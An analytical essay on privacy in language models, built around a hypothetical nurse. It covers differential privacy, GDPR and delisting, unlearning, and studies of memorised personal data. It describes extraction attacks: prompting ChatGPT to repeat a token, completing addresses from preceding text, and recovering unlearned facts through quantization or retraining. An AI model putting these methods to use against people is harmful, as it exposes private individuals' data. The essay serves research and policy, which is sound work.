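Defenders can start by making each person the unit of privacy. The program then combines the gradients from everything one user wrote and clips the total, so a patient with 400 posts is held to the same limit as one with a single post. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies this approach for fine-tuning. Sinha and McKenna agree that users would be a better unit than sequences wherever developers can tell which user wrote each text. Forums suit this approach because every post carries a username, so a developer could group borrowed_bean's posts without knowing who she is.

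The drawback is that a dataset contains far fewer people than sequences. McKenna and colleagues estimate that even Reddit's 130 million daily users would support only a very small model at an ε of 1. Grouping text by username also does not cover what others write about Vale.

*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution to this last problem. It lets each text belong to several people, and the developer selects a subset in which nobody is linked to more than a fixed number of texts. If the limit were five, a reply that quotes borrowed_bean would count towards her limit as well as its author's. Once either of them reached five, the developer would discard any further texts linked to that person. Lowering the limit discards more data, while raising it requires more noise. A simple method that goes through the texts one by one did about as well as more elaborate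 ones.

Somebody still has to list the people each text concerns. This is easy when a reply quotes a username, but much harder when it mentions "the nurse on nights who had the same operation". Researchers still often avoid this difficulty. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protected 148 Enron employees as whole users, but used only emails from their sent folders and left out received and forwarded messages because these have several authors.

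Deduplication, which means removing repeated passages before training, can reduce the number of sequences about one person. If nine of the ten sequences about Vale's kidney are copies of one post, removing them brings ε back from 20 to 2. But software finds copies by comparing wording, so it would miss posts by patients who discuss her transplant in their own words. The figure of 20 may also be too high. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a way to calculate the guarantee for a group exactly instead of multiplying the single-sequence figure by the size of the group. A developer could use it to publish figures for groups of ten or a hundred sequences, whereas Google published one only for single sequences.

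Many developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, where its drawbacks are smaller. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) tested a model on MNLI, which measures how well it can tell whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored 87.8% with ε at 6.7 and 90.2% without privacy. Progress since then has been uneven, and Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, still calls the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning substantial. This approach suits a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes. It does not protect the kidney thread if the model saw it in pre-training, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

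The defenders' best evidence is that models leak much less than the bounds allow, which Brown and colleagues also concede. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, repeating each between one and 50 times. They gave four small models the text preceding each detail and checked whether the model supplied it. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B supplied 88.1% of the details it had seen ten times. After private fine-tuning with ε at 5, none of the four models supplied any details in 9,600 attempts. Ten further random tries for each detail also failed. By the basic rule, the bound for a detail repeated 50 times is ε = 250, which allows any amount of leakage.

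Some of this protection may reflect how little the models learned. VaultGemma's score on MNLI fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, which is no better than guessing among three answers. The result for Gemma 2 2B is more persuasive because its score fell only from 86.5% to 73.8%. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks or larger models might give different results. They also found that private pre-training does not protect data that a developer adds later. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma supplied 45.8% of the details it had seen 50 times.

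A developer can reasonably use such tests to decide whether private training is worth its drawbacks, but they can't replace the guarantee of differential privacy because they cover only the attacks that somebody has tried. People who filter training text can also report that their tests found few leaks, and differential privacy was proposed as offering more than that.

### What the guarantee never covers

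Even a perfect choice of record would leave widely repeated facts unprotected. This is deliberate, because a model has to learn that Paris is the capital of France from the many texts that mention it. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma will generally be able to supply a fact if many of its training sequences contain it. The same mathematics applies to a home address that a harassment campaign has posted on hundreds of pages. Private training therefore protects victims of such campaigns less than it protects most people, even though they need more protection.

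The guarantee also permits inference. From thousands of patients' posts, a model can learn which drugs people take after a transplant and which hospitals perform the operation, and it would have learned this without Vale's posts. If someone then pastes borrowed_bean's posts into a chat and asks where she lives, the definition doesn't prevent the model from using that knowledge to answer, though a privately trained model may answer badly because it is less capable.

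Private training, however strict, doesn't limit what an assistant can look up. An assistant with a search tool can still open the kidney thread and the clinic's staff page and compare them while Vale's manager waits.

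## The view that the person concerned should decide

Under the first four views, someone other than Dorrit Vale decides what an assistant may say about her: whoever published the fact, the members of a forum, the designers of a filter or the developer who picks ε. People who hold the fifth view want the decision to start with Vale. They would let her find out what a company's model says about her, correct it and have it removed, even if the information is already public. European data-protection law comes closest to this view.

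### A claim that survives publication

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Unlike California's Act, it has no general exception for public information. Vale could ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about her, tell it to correct or erase that data, or object to how the data is used. The company normally has a month to respond.

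Vale can invoke these rights, but none of them gives her the final say. A company may refuse to erase data that it needs to exercise freedom of expression, for example, and regulators and courts settle disputes.

The best argument for letting the person concerned decide is that she knows things about her situation that nobody else does. A clinic's staff page is harmless to most nurses, but if one of Vale's colleagues has left a violent husband, he can use the page to find her. A filter can't tell her apart from the other nurses, and a norm about staff pages would treat them all alike. People may also want a say over statements that don't trouble them. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) showed people what GPT-4o associated with their names. The participants saw no privacy violation in 87% of the outputs, but 72% of them wanted to be able to erase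 or correct what the model associated with their names.

The GDPR is stricter about health data, which a company needs a special ground to use. One such ground is that the person has "manifestly" made the data public. Vale disclosed the transplant publicly only under the name borrowed_bean, so a company whose assistant told her manager about it would struggle to rely on this ground.

### Google Spain and the right to be delisted

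In 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a Spanish newspaper, printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts owed by Mario Costeja González. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still brought them up, though he had settled the matter years earlier. He asked Spain's data-protection authority to make the newspaper remove the pages and to make Google stop linking to them. The authority rejected the first request because the newspaper had a legal reason to publish, but it granted the second, and Google challenged that decision in court.

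In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Google in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*. The judges reasoned that searching a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life, which is close to the aggregation argument. The person's rights therefore override, as a rule, both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by that name. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes an exception when the person's role in public life, or another particular reason, gives the public a stronger interest. HIIG's *The right to be forgotten in the digital age* adds that using accurate data can be lawful at first and become unlawful as the data lose their relevance, and that a search engine may have to delist a page that its publisher can lawfully keep online.

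European regulators, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, explained how to apply the judgment in *Guidelines on the Implementation* (2014). The guidelines list 13 criteria, none of which is decisive alone. The table applies some of them to the newspaper's item about Vale's charity swim, assuming that she lives in the EU and wants Google to stop showing the item in searches for her name.

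| Criterion | The charity-swim item | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have a role in public life? | No | delisting |
| Was she a minor at the time? | No | neither side |
| Is the item accurate? | Yes | keeping the link |
| Is it still relevant? | It is eleven years old | delisting |
| Is it sensitive? | It gives her age but nothing about her health | keeping the link |

Her request could succeed or fail. Lexgo's *Europe's right to be forgotten* explains that relevance is closely related to the age of the information, and that delisting is more likely when factual errors give a misleading impression of someone.

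Private people are the main users of this right. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google receives requests about an average of 47,000 web addresses a month, 84% of them from private individuals. Nearly half fall into categories where Google approves 3.4–34.4% of requests, including professional information and things the requesters wrote themselves. It approves 48.2–96.8% of requests in more sensitive categories, such as home addresses and sexual orientation.

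Delisting wouldn't help Vale with the kidney thread, because the right covers only searches on her name, which the thread doesn't contain.

### Whether a model contains personal data

Google can delist a page by changing an entry in its index, but a language model has no such entry to change. European regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models don't store personal data. In its example, software splits the name of a woman called Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in many other words. Training teaches the model that "ller" often follows "Mü", which the commissioner regards as a fact about German, not about her. The Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses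 as personal data, but unlike a fragment such as "ller", these point to a particular car or connection.

The commissioner adds that extraction takes expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and requires the original training data to confirm that the output is real. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. On this view, Vale's rights cover what people type into an assistant and what it answers, but she can't demand a change to the weights. A clinic could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

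Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers that a model can "absorb" personal data into its weights, and that encoded information still relates to a person if someone can get it back out. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the data:

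- that someone could extract that person's data from the model;
- that a query would produce the data, whether or not the user intended it.

Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The cost of an attack, the uniqueness of the training records and who has access to the model all matter. A model that only a hospital's staff can use may pass when a public one would not.

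The EDPB's argument about tokens is more convincing than the commissioner's. An ordinary text file also stores a name as numbers, one for each letter, and those letters occur in other names too. The useful question is whether anyone can recover the name together with the fact. GPT-2 produced Peter W.'s phone number without any fine-tuning, and a stranger could have called it without seeing the training data. The commissioner has a stronger point about effort, because the study that found Peter W. generated texts on a scale that nobody is likely to match just to learn about one nurse. But a model fails the EDPB's test if even one person's number comes up easily, so the test is hard for a large public model to pass.

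Under the EDPB's opinion, a clinic that adopts somebody else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, unless the model is anonymous. The opinion also allows developers to train on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", need the data to pursue it, and don't override the interests of the people concerned. One factor is whether those people know that their data are online, and Vale may not know about the staff page.

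A later judgment concerns text without names. After the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their identities with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice ruled on the case in September 2025. Its press release *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) explains that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, but that pseudonymised data aren't personal data for everyone in all cases. They may be personal for the agency, which can look up the codes, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of finding out who wrote the comments. The agency's duty to inform people still depended on what it knew when it collected the comments.

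Borrowed_bean's posts relate to whoever wrote them, so their status as personal data depends on whether a developer could realistically identify her. If an assistant can match the thread to the clinic's staff page in a few minutes, the posts are probably personal data for the company that runs the assistant. As models get better at re-identifying people, European law should cover more forum text.

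### The law at the end of 2026

German regulators have moved towards the EDPB's position. The data-protection authority of the state of Baden-Württemberg accepts that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The authority also expects providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

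The Court of Justice had not ruled on models when the Hamburg commissioner wrote, and German courts have since ruled only on related questions. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because the models reproduced them in response to simple prompts. That was a copyright case, but its reasoning fits poorly with the claim that weights contain only patterns of language.

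EU legislators are also revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One change would make the definition of personal data depend on whether the organisation holding the data could identify someone. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor thought this would narrow the definition further than the Court's judgments do. Member states rejected the change. White confirms in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that their joint position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

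The EU Council changed its position on AI training. A draft of 15 April 2026 rejected a new article that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train models. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated this as final, but the October position includes such an article. noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, objects in *AI* (2026) that the article would create a presumption in companies' favour, even for people who have never been their customers. The text mentions the right to object, but noyb points out that people already have that right. White describes the same provisions more mildly, as clarifications with safeguards.

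None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the institutions will then negotiate. If the article remains in the final law, Vale could still object to a developer's use of her posts, but she would first have to find out which developers had them.

### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

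Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with three sons and no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder the third. It said the two boys' bodies had been found in a pond in Trondheim in December 2020. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. The answer was right about his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the invented ages were about as far apart as the real ones.

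He complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Datatilsynet, Norway's data-protection authority. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune its model to stop producing false results about Holmen, and suggested a fine. OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Datatilsynet doesn't appear to have published a decision by December 2026.

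It is unclear why ChatGPT gave this answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and that noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. The outlet asked ChatGPT and four other assistants the same question and couldn't reproduce the story. noyb told the outlet that other accounts had produced the false answer, but shared no evidence. The earlier questions may have influenced the reply, though they would hardly excuse it.

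ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about Holmen and no longer calls him a murderer. noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system (Dawn, 2025). But if the model generated the murder story from general patterns in crime reporting, its weights may contain no false record of Holmen to erase, only a tendency to invent details when it has little information about a person.

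The Holmen case still supports letting the person concerned decide, because the other approaches would do little to help him. A filter can't remove a false murder claim that appears on no web page, and differential privacy limits what a model learns from a text but doesn't stop it from making things up. Holmen was also the person best placed to spot the error. But he found it only because he asked the model about himself, and a neighbour could have seen the claim before he did.

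### Blocking a name

The quickest remedy is to stop the assistant from writing the person's name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed it. It had also invented an accusation of sexual harassment against Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and removed the block on that name.

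A block of this kind acts on a string of letters, so it affects everyone with the same name. A teacher called David Mayer could not have had ChatGPT draft a letter with his signature, and a student could not have asked about an author of that name. Anyone could also have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding the name in it. The block also does not stop users from asking about a person by description. If OpenAI blocked "Dorrit Vale", a user could still ask about the nurse in Lower Tansy who did a charity swim.

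heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that when noyb complained earlier about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the data. A more precise filter would check each draft answer for particular facts about particular people and remove only those. The company would need a list of those facts. To keep her transplant out of answers, Vale would have to tell the company about it, and to explain where the information came from, she would have to admit to being borrowed_bean, so the list would contain the link she wants nobody to make.

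She could avoid this by making two separate requests. Without giving her name, she could prove that she controls the forum account by posting a code there, and ask the company never to name the account's owner. Under her own name, she could ask the company not to discuss Dorrit Vale's health, without saying whether there is anything to discuss. A company could apply both rules to every private individual without being asked.

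### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A simple version continues training with two aims, to predict the unwanted text badly and everything else well:

minimise (error on text to keep) − λ × (error on text to forget)

The number λ sets how strongly the program works to remove the unwanted text from the model. If λ is too low, the model retains the text, and if it is too high, the model gets worse at other things.

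In 2024 Shi, Lee and colleagues used a benchmark called *MUSE* to test eight methods for making models with seven billion weights forget some of their training text. Most methods reduced the models' ability to recite or answer questions about the unwanted books and news articles, but often made the models generally less useful. The methods also worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as requests from the public would.

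Facts that a model seems to have unlearned can also return. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the weights of unlearned models to four bits each, a common way to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding largely cancelled the change. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the facts had still been in the weights.

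Both attacks require access to the weights, so they matter most for open models, which anyone can download, and less for ChatGPT, where a stranger can only type questions. These tests are also two years old, and newer methods may do better. But Staufer notes that cleverly worded prompts have also recovered unlearned information, and that removal is hard to confirm because facts in a model are entangled with one another.

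Staufer also points out a more basic problem, which is that unlearning methods start from a list of data to forget, but someone asking a company to forget them doesn't know what the model has learned. Someone asking a search engine to remove a page can give its web address. Staufer's proposed test compares how readily a model completes a sentence about a person with the true answer and with false ones, such as "nurse" and "carpenter" for Vale's job. It then corrects for how likely each answer would be for anybody, or for people with similar names. This could produce the missing list, but the tester has to know the true answers beforehand, so Vale would again have to disclose her transplant to find out whether the model had learned about it.

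### Retraining without the data

To be sure that a model has learned nothing from a text, a developer must train one without it. Retraining for every removal request isn't feasible. If an AI company received as many requests as Google does, it would have to handle more than 1,500 web addresses a day, and a large training run takes far longer than a day. Some researchers propose training separate parts of a model on separate slices of the data, so that a deletion affects only one part, but the developer has to plan for this from the start.

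A more realistic policy is to collect removal requests and leave the data out of the next model. People would then wait months while the old model stayed in use. Copies of an open model would remain on other people's computers indefinitely. The new model may also reveal details about other people that the old one did not, as Borkar and colleagues found with email addresses.

Retraining a model without any mention of Holmen would not reliably help him either, because the model would have even less information about him and might generate a different false claim.

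### Free expression and shared names

Critics of *Google Spain* compared the judgment to letting people remove cards from a library's catalogue, and argued that the public had lost most from it. A businessman can want an old fraud forgotten as sincerely as Vale wants information about her kidney kept private. Companies may find it cheaper to grant a request than to defend the public's right to read the page, and people who might have searched for it never learn that it is missing. In the United States, a law forcing such removals would have to contend with the First Amendment cases on truthful publication.

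Defenders reply that delisting has a narrow effect. The page stays online, and readers can still find it with other search terms, as an LSE analysis of the regulators' guidelines points out. Under those guidelines, regulators should also weigh the public's right to receive information, and the businessman's role in public life would count against his request.

This reply works for some remedies against models but not for others. Declining to give Vale's age when someone asks about her by name resembles delisting, since anyone can still read the newspaper's page. Unlearning goes further because it may remove a fact from every answer, including one to a historian who asks about charity swims in Lower Tansy and has never heard of Vale. Blocking her name would affect every subject in which it occurs. People who accept *Google Spain* therefore have reason to prefer narrow rules about answers over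 changes to the weights, at least for true information.

It is also hard to prove which person a name refers to. Google asks for a document that verifies the requester's identity, and the web address shows which page is at issue. A passport would prove that someone is called Dorrit Vale, but not that she is the Dorrit Vale in a model's answer. Staufer and colleagues add that models may mix up people who share a name, or give an unknown person the traits of a famous namesake. Adding context, such as a town, helps identify the right person but may also steer the model towards stereotypes about people who live there.

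Shared names are less of a problem for false statements than for true ones. If ChatGPT falsely tells users that Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim killed his children, readers there will think of the man they know, so he should be able to have the statement corrected. With true statements, people who share a name may want different things. One Dorrit Vale may want her job kept out of answers while another relies on it to attract patients, and a company that can't tell them apart will fail one of them. The company could ask for a detail that separates the two, such as a workplace, and apply the request only to answers that match, but it would then be collecting more information about private individuals.

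## How much models remember about ordinary people

Dorrit Vale can ask a company to remove what its model has learned about her, but the model may have learned nothing. Several of the five views depend on how often that is the case. If models seldom retain anything about people who appear on only one or two web pages, filtering those people's names out of the training text, or adding noise to hide them, gives them little extra protection.

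### Copied text, remembered facts and guesses

Suppose the clinic's staff page contains the line "Dorrit Vale, staff nurse, extension 4417". A model has memorised the line verbatim if it continues with "4417" when someone gives it the words before the number. It has memorised the fact that Vale is a nurse if it can produce that fact in any wording.

A correct answer may also be a guess. A model that had never processed Vale's name could still correctly say that she is a woman, speaks English and has killed nobody. It could also guess her email address if her clinic forms addresses from first names and surnames. To tell memory from guessing, researchers need a comparison, such as the same question about an invented person or about someone whose details were not in the training data. Much of the disagreement over how much models remember is about whether that comparison was good enough.

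### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) explain how they came across Peter W., the man whose phone number GPT-2 produced. They had GPT-2 generate a large number of texts, a third of them from short snippets of web text and the rest without a prompt, then looked for the ones it had copied from its training data. One of their methods used an ordinary file-compression program, which can shrink a list of the numbers from 1 to 100 because the list follows a pattern, but can hardly shrink a random string of digits. If GPT-2 gave a high probability to text that the program could hardly shrink, that text had probably been in the training data. Among the texts that began with web snippets, 67% of those they picked out with this method and checked were copies.

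Carlini and colleagues searched the web for the GPT-2 outputs that seemed most likely to be memorized, and had OpenAI compare them with the training data. Of the 604 copies they confirmed, 46 contained people's names outside news reports, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Peter W., whose details GPT-2 reproduced, had shared them as the contact for a software project. He let the researchers publish a partly masked version of the output.

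The study gives little idea of the risk to any one person, because Carlini and colleagues collected whatever GPT-2 generated and did not ask it about anyone by name.

GPT-2 only continued text, whereas ChatGPT had gone through post-training. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that post-training had not removed what the model had memorised. When a prompt made ChatGPT repeat a token, its output included training data, and some of the recovered passages contained personal information. If a model reveals no personal information in ordinary conversation, that is therefore weak evidence that it has memorised none.

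### Repetition, model size and the length of the cue

Models tend to memorise strings that appear often in their training data. Borkar and colleagues cite 2022 research that found duplication strongly affects memorisation. Carlini and colleagues' simplest method found only text that had probably appeared many times.

Text from a single page can also appear repeatedly during training. A page may print the same phone number in several places, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on its data about 12 times over, so a number printed ten times on one page would have appeared about 120 times. But repetition isn't essential, since Borkar and colleagues extracted email addresses that appeared only once in their fine-tuning text.

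Larger models memorise more. Subramani and colleagues checked 1,750 pattern matches from the Pile by hand and collected 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They then gave six Pythia models, which are open models trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and checked whether each model continued with exactly that detail. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of the details, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%. The table breaks this down for five of the models.

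| Weights | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with country code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Email and IP addresses account for nearly all of the increase. The percentages for phone numbers are based on very few cases, and the largest model's works out to about 6 numbers completed out of 142. The models got the area code right about five times as often as the whole number, and an area code alone could reveal roughly where someone lives. The figures count details rather than people, so a company's enquiries address counts as much as a patient's private one.

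*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights that was also trained on the Pile. The test tried to recover the addresses of 308 people who appear in the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. GPT-J completed more addresses when it was given more of the preceding text.

| Tokens of preceding text | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
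| Addresses completed | 1.0% | 3.9% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 19.8% | 21.4% |

A stranger who has the 150 tokens before an address usually has the page it came from, and so already has the address. These tests therefore measure what a model stores better than what a stranger could learn from it. But if, for example, the clinic had deleted Vale's extension from the staff page after a developer copied the page, someone could give a model the rest of the text and ask it to fill in the extension.

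### Asking with only a name

Someone curious about Vale would more likely start with her name. When Nakka and colleagues gave GPT-J only a name and a request for the email address, it was right for 2.6% of people on the best single try. Over 256 tries, using four wordings, it gave the right address at least once for 14.0%. When asked for phone numbers, it was right for about one of 436 people (0.2%) on a single try and about two (0.5%) over 256 tries.

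This test can count a success even when the right answer comes with as many as 255 wrong ones. Nakka and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find the right one by sending emails or calling the numbers. A determined stalker might do that, but most people who ask an assistant about a neighbour would not. GPT-J also hadn't gone through post-training, and the researchers did not test assistants, which may refuse such requests.

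Biographical facts are easier to recover than contact details, at least for people with some public record. Staufer used his test, which compares a true answer with false ones, on 200 people listed in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. He chose 100 with a large web presence and 100 with a small one, based on page views, article length and the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers them. For each person he tested occupation, languages, birthplace, sex and citizenship, using 11 wordings and 100 false answers per fact.

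Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known group and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known group. These figures use a strict measure that penalises a model for getting a fact right in only some wordings. When one successful wording was enough, the well-known group's figure exceeded 80% for every type of fact. The looser measure may be closer to what a persistent user could find out.

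Larger models did not always remember more. The version of Llama with 70 billion weights scored 18.7% for the lesser-known group, less than the version with eight billion. But when larger models ranked the true answer first, they tended to do so by a wider margin. Adding other true facts about a person to the prompt lowered every model's scores, so mentioning that Vale lives in Lower Tansy might not help.

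Even Staufer's lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, which repeat exactly the kinds of fact he tested, while Vale has no entry. The drop from 38.8% to 22.4% suggests that a model would remember less about her than about them, but his data can't show how much less.

### How much the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that tests like these mistake guessing for memory. They measure how much of the answer a prompt already contains. In simplified form, their formula is

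cue overlap = longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of answer

If a prompt contains the name Dorrit Vale and the part of her email address before the @ sign is "dvale7", the longest run of characters the two share is "vale". That is 4 of the 6 characters in "dvale7", so the overlap is 67%. For "dorritvale" it would be 100%, and for "nurse83" only 14%. A model that completes "nurse83" has probably memorised it, but it could produce "dorritvale" just by following a common format.

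Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given 100 tokens of preceding text, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap between the prompt and the email address was 90% when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 50%, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the phone numbers came just after a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

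Prompts that contained only a name led to the same conclusion. About 80% of the email addresses the models recovered were Gmail addresses, and most of them were based on the person's name. The models could also work out such addresses for people who were not in the training data, which memory cannot explain.

A model can often guess an email address from a person's name, which is a good reason to discount the 14.0% of addresses that Nakka and colleagues recovered from names alone. GPT-J recovered hardly any phone numbers, which have no connection with names. Some of the 19.6% in Subramani and colleagues' table may also be guesses, because a person's name often comes shortly before the email address.

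But Luo and colleagues go further when they conclude that leakage is rare and hard to exploit. Their models completed about 1% of email addresses, whereas the largest Pythia model completed almost 20% with half as many weights, so their models may have memorised few addresses in the first place. They do report similar results with a model and dataset from earlier work. Their method also excludes some addresses that a model has memorised, because completing an address that resembles its owner's name isn't evidence of memory.

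An unwanted email is just as unwelcome to Vale whether a model recalled her address or guessed it. But removing the staff page from the training data could stop a model only from recalling her address, not from working it out.

### When later training brings addresses back

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tried to exclude guesses from the start. They chose 200 people from the Enron emails and left out anyone whose address followed one of six common formats, such as firstname.surname. They also invented 100 employees with made-up addresses, which a model could produce only by guessing.

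Zhang and Mireshghallah tested whether ordinary post-training could make a model reveal more. They trained three open models using reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones, a method developers now often use. The training data consisted of 1,052 factual questions with short answers from Wikipedia and contained no email addresses. Before and after training, they asked the models for each of the 200 addresses in five wordings, with ten tries per wording. In a second test, they named no one and asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

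| Model | Weights | Addresses recovered from names, before and after | Real addresses listed without names, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% → 5.0% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 5.0% → 13.5% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% → 37.0% | 50 → 83 |

The training could not have taught the models these addresses. The models probably already had them in their weights but rarely produced them, until rewards for correct answers to obscure questions made recall more reliable in general. DeepSeek-V3.1 listed more addresses after training, but the share that were genuine stayed at about 82%, and no model produced an address for an invented employee. DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused exactly as often as before, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability would have missed the change.

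The second test directly answers Luo and colleagues, because the prompt contained nobody's name. The first is less conclusive than it looks. The invented addresses combined part of a name with two arbitrary digits, which made them almost impossible to guess. Some of the real addresses may have been easier to guess, for instance if they used a nickname. A fairer comparison would have used similar real addresses that were not in the training data.

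The size of the effect may not carry over to other training either. Zhang and Mireshghallah report results from the point in training at which each model recovered the most addresses, and a developer would have no reason to stop there. They describe their training questions as free of personal information, but one of their examples asks for a named person's birthday. The training therefore rewarded recalling rare facts about people, and training on mathematics might have less effect.

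The Enron employees are also unusual because their addresses can appear in the header of every message they sent or received, so a model may have processed each address many times. Still, the number of addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered rose from 31 of 200 to 74, which is too large a change to ignore. A developer that tests for leaks should test the finished model, since a model that passes halfway through training may fail later.

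No comparable measurements seem to be public for the newest closed models. Outsiders can question these models but can't search their training data to see which answers are memorized.

### What GPT-4o produced about 303 Europeans

The best evidence about people like Vale comes from *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026). The study recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries through Prolific. Each participant typed in a full name, chose three of 50 personal features and entered the true answers. A tool then questioned GPT-4o, and the participants judged its answers. GPT-4o's top answer was right 45% of the time overall and at least 60% of the time for 11 of the features. The table shows five of these 11 features and six on which GPT-4o did badly.

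| Feature | Top answer correct | Participants who thought the information was online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| Number of people killed | 87.5% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 83.6% | 44.3% |
| Native language | 76.8% | 66.1% |
| Eye colour | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Place of residence | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Employer | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Occupation | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Date of birth | 4.4% | 48.9% |
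| Medical condition | 0% | 33.3% |
| Phone number | 0% | 50.0% |

Most of the successes are things a person could guess. A first name usually reveals someone's sex, and a full name often suggests a native language. Only eight participants asked how many people they had killed, and "none" is a safe answer for almost anyone. The result for awards received, another of the 11 features, is based on three people.

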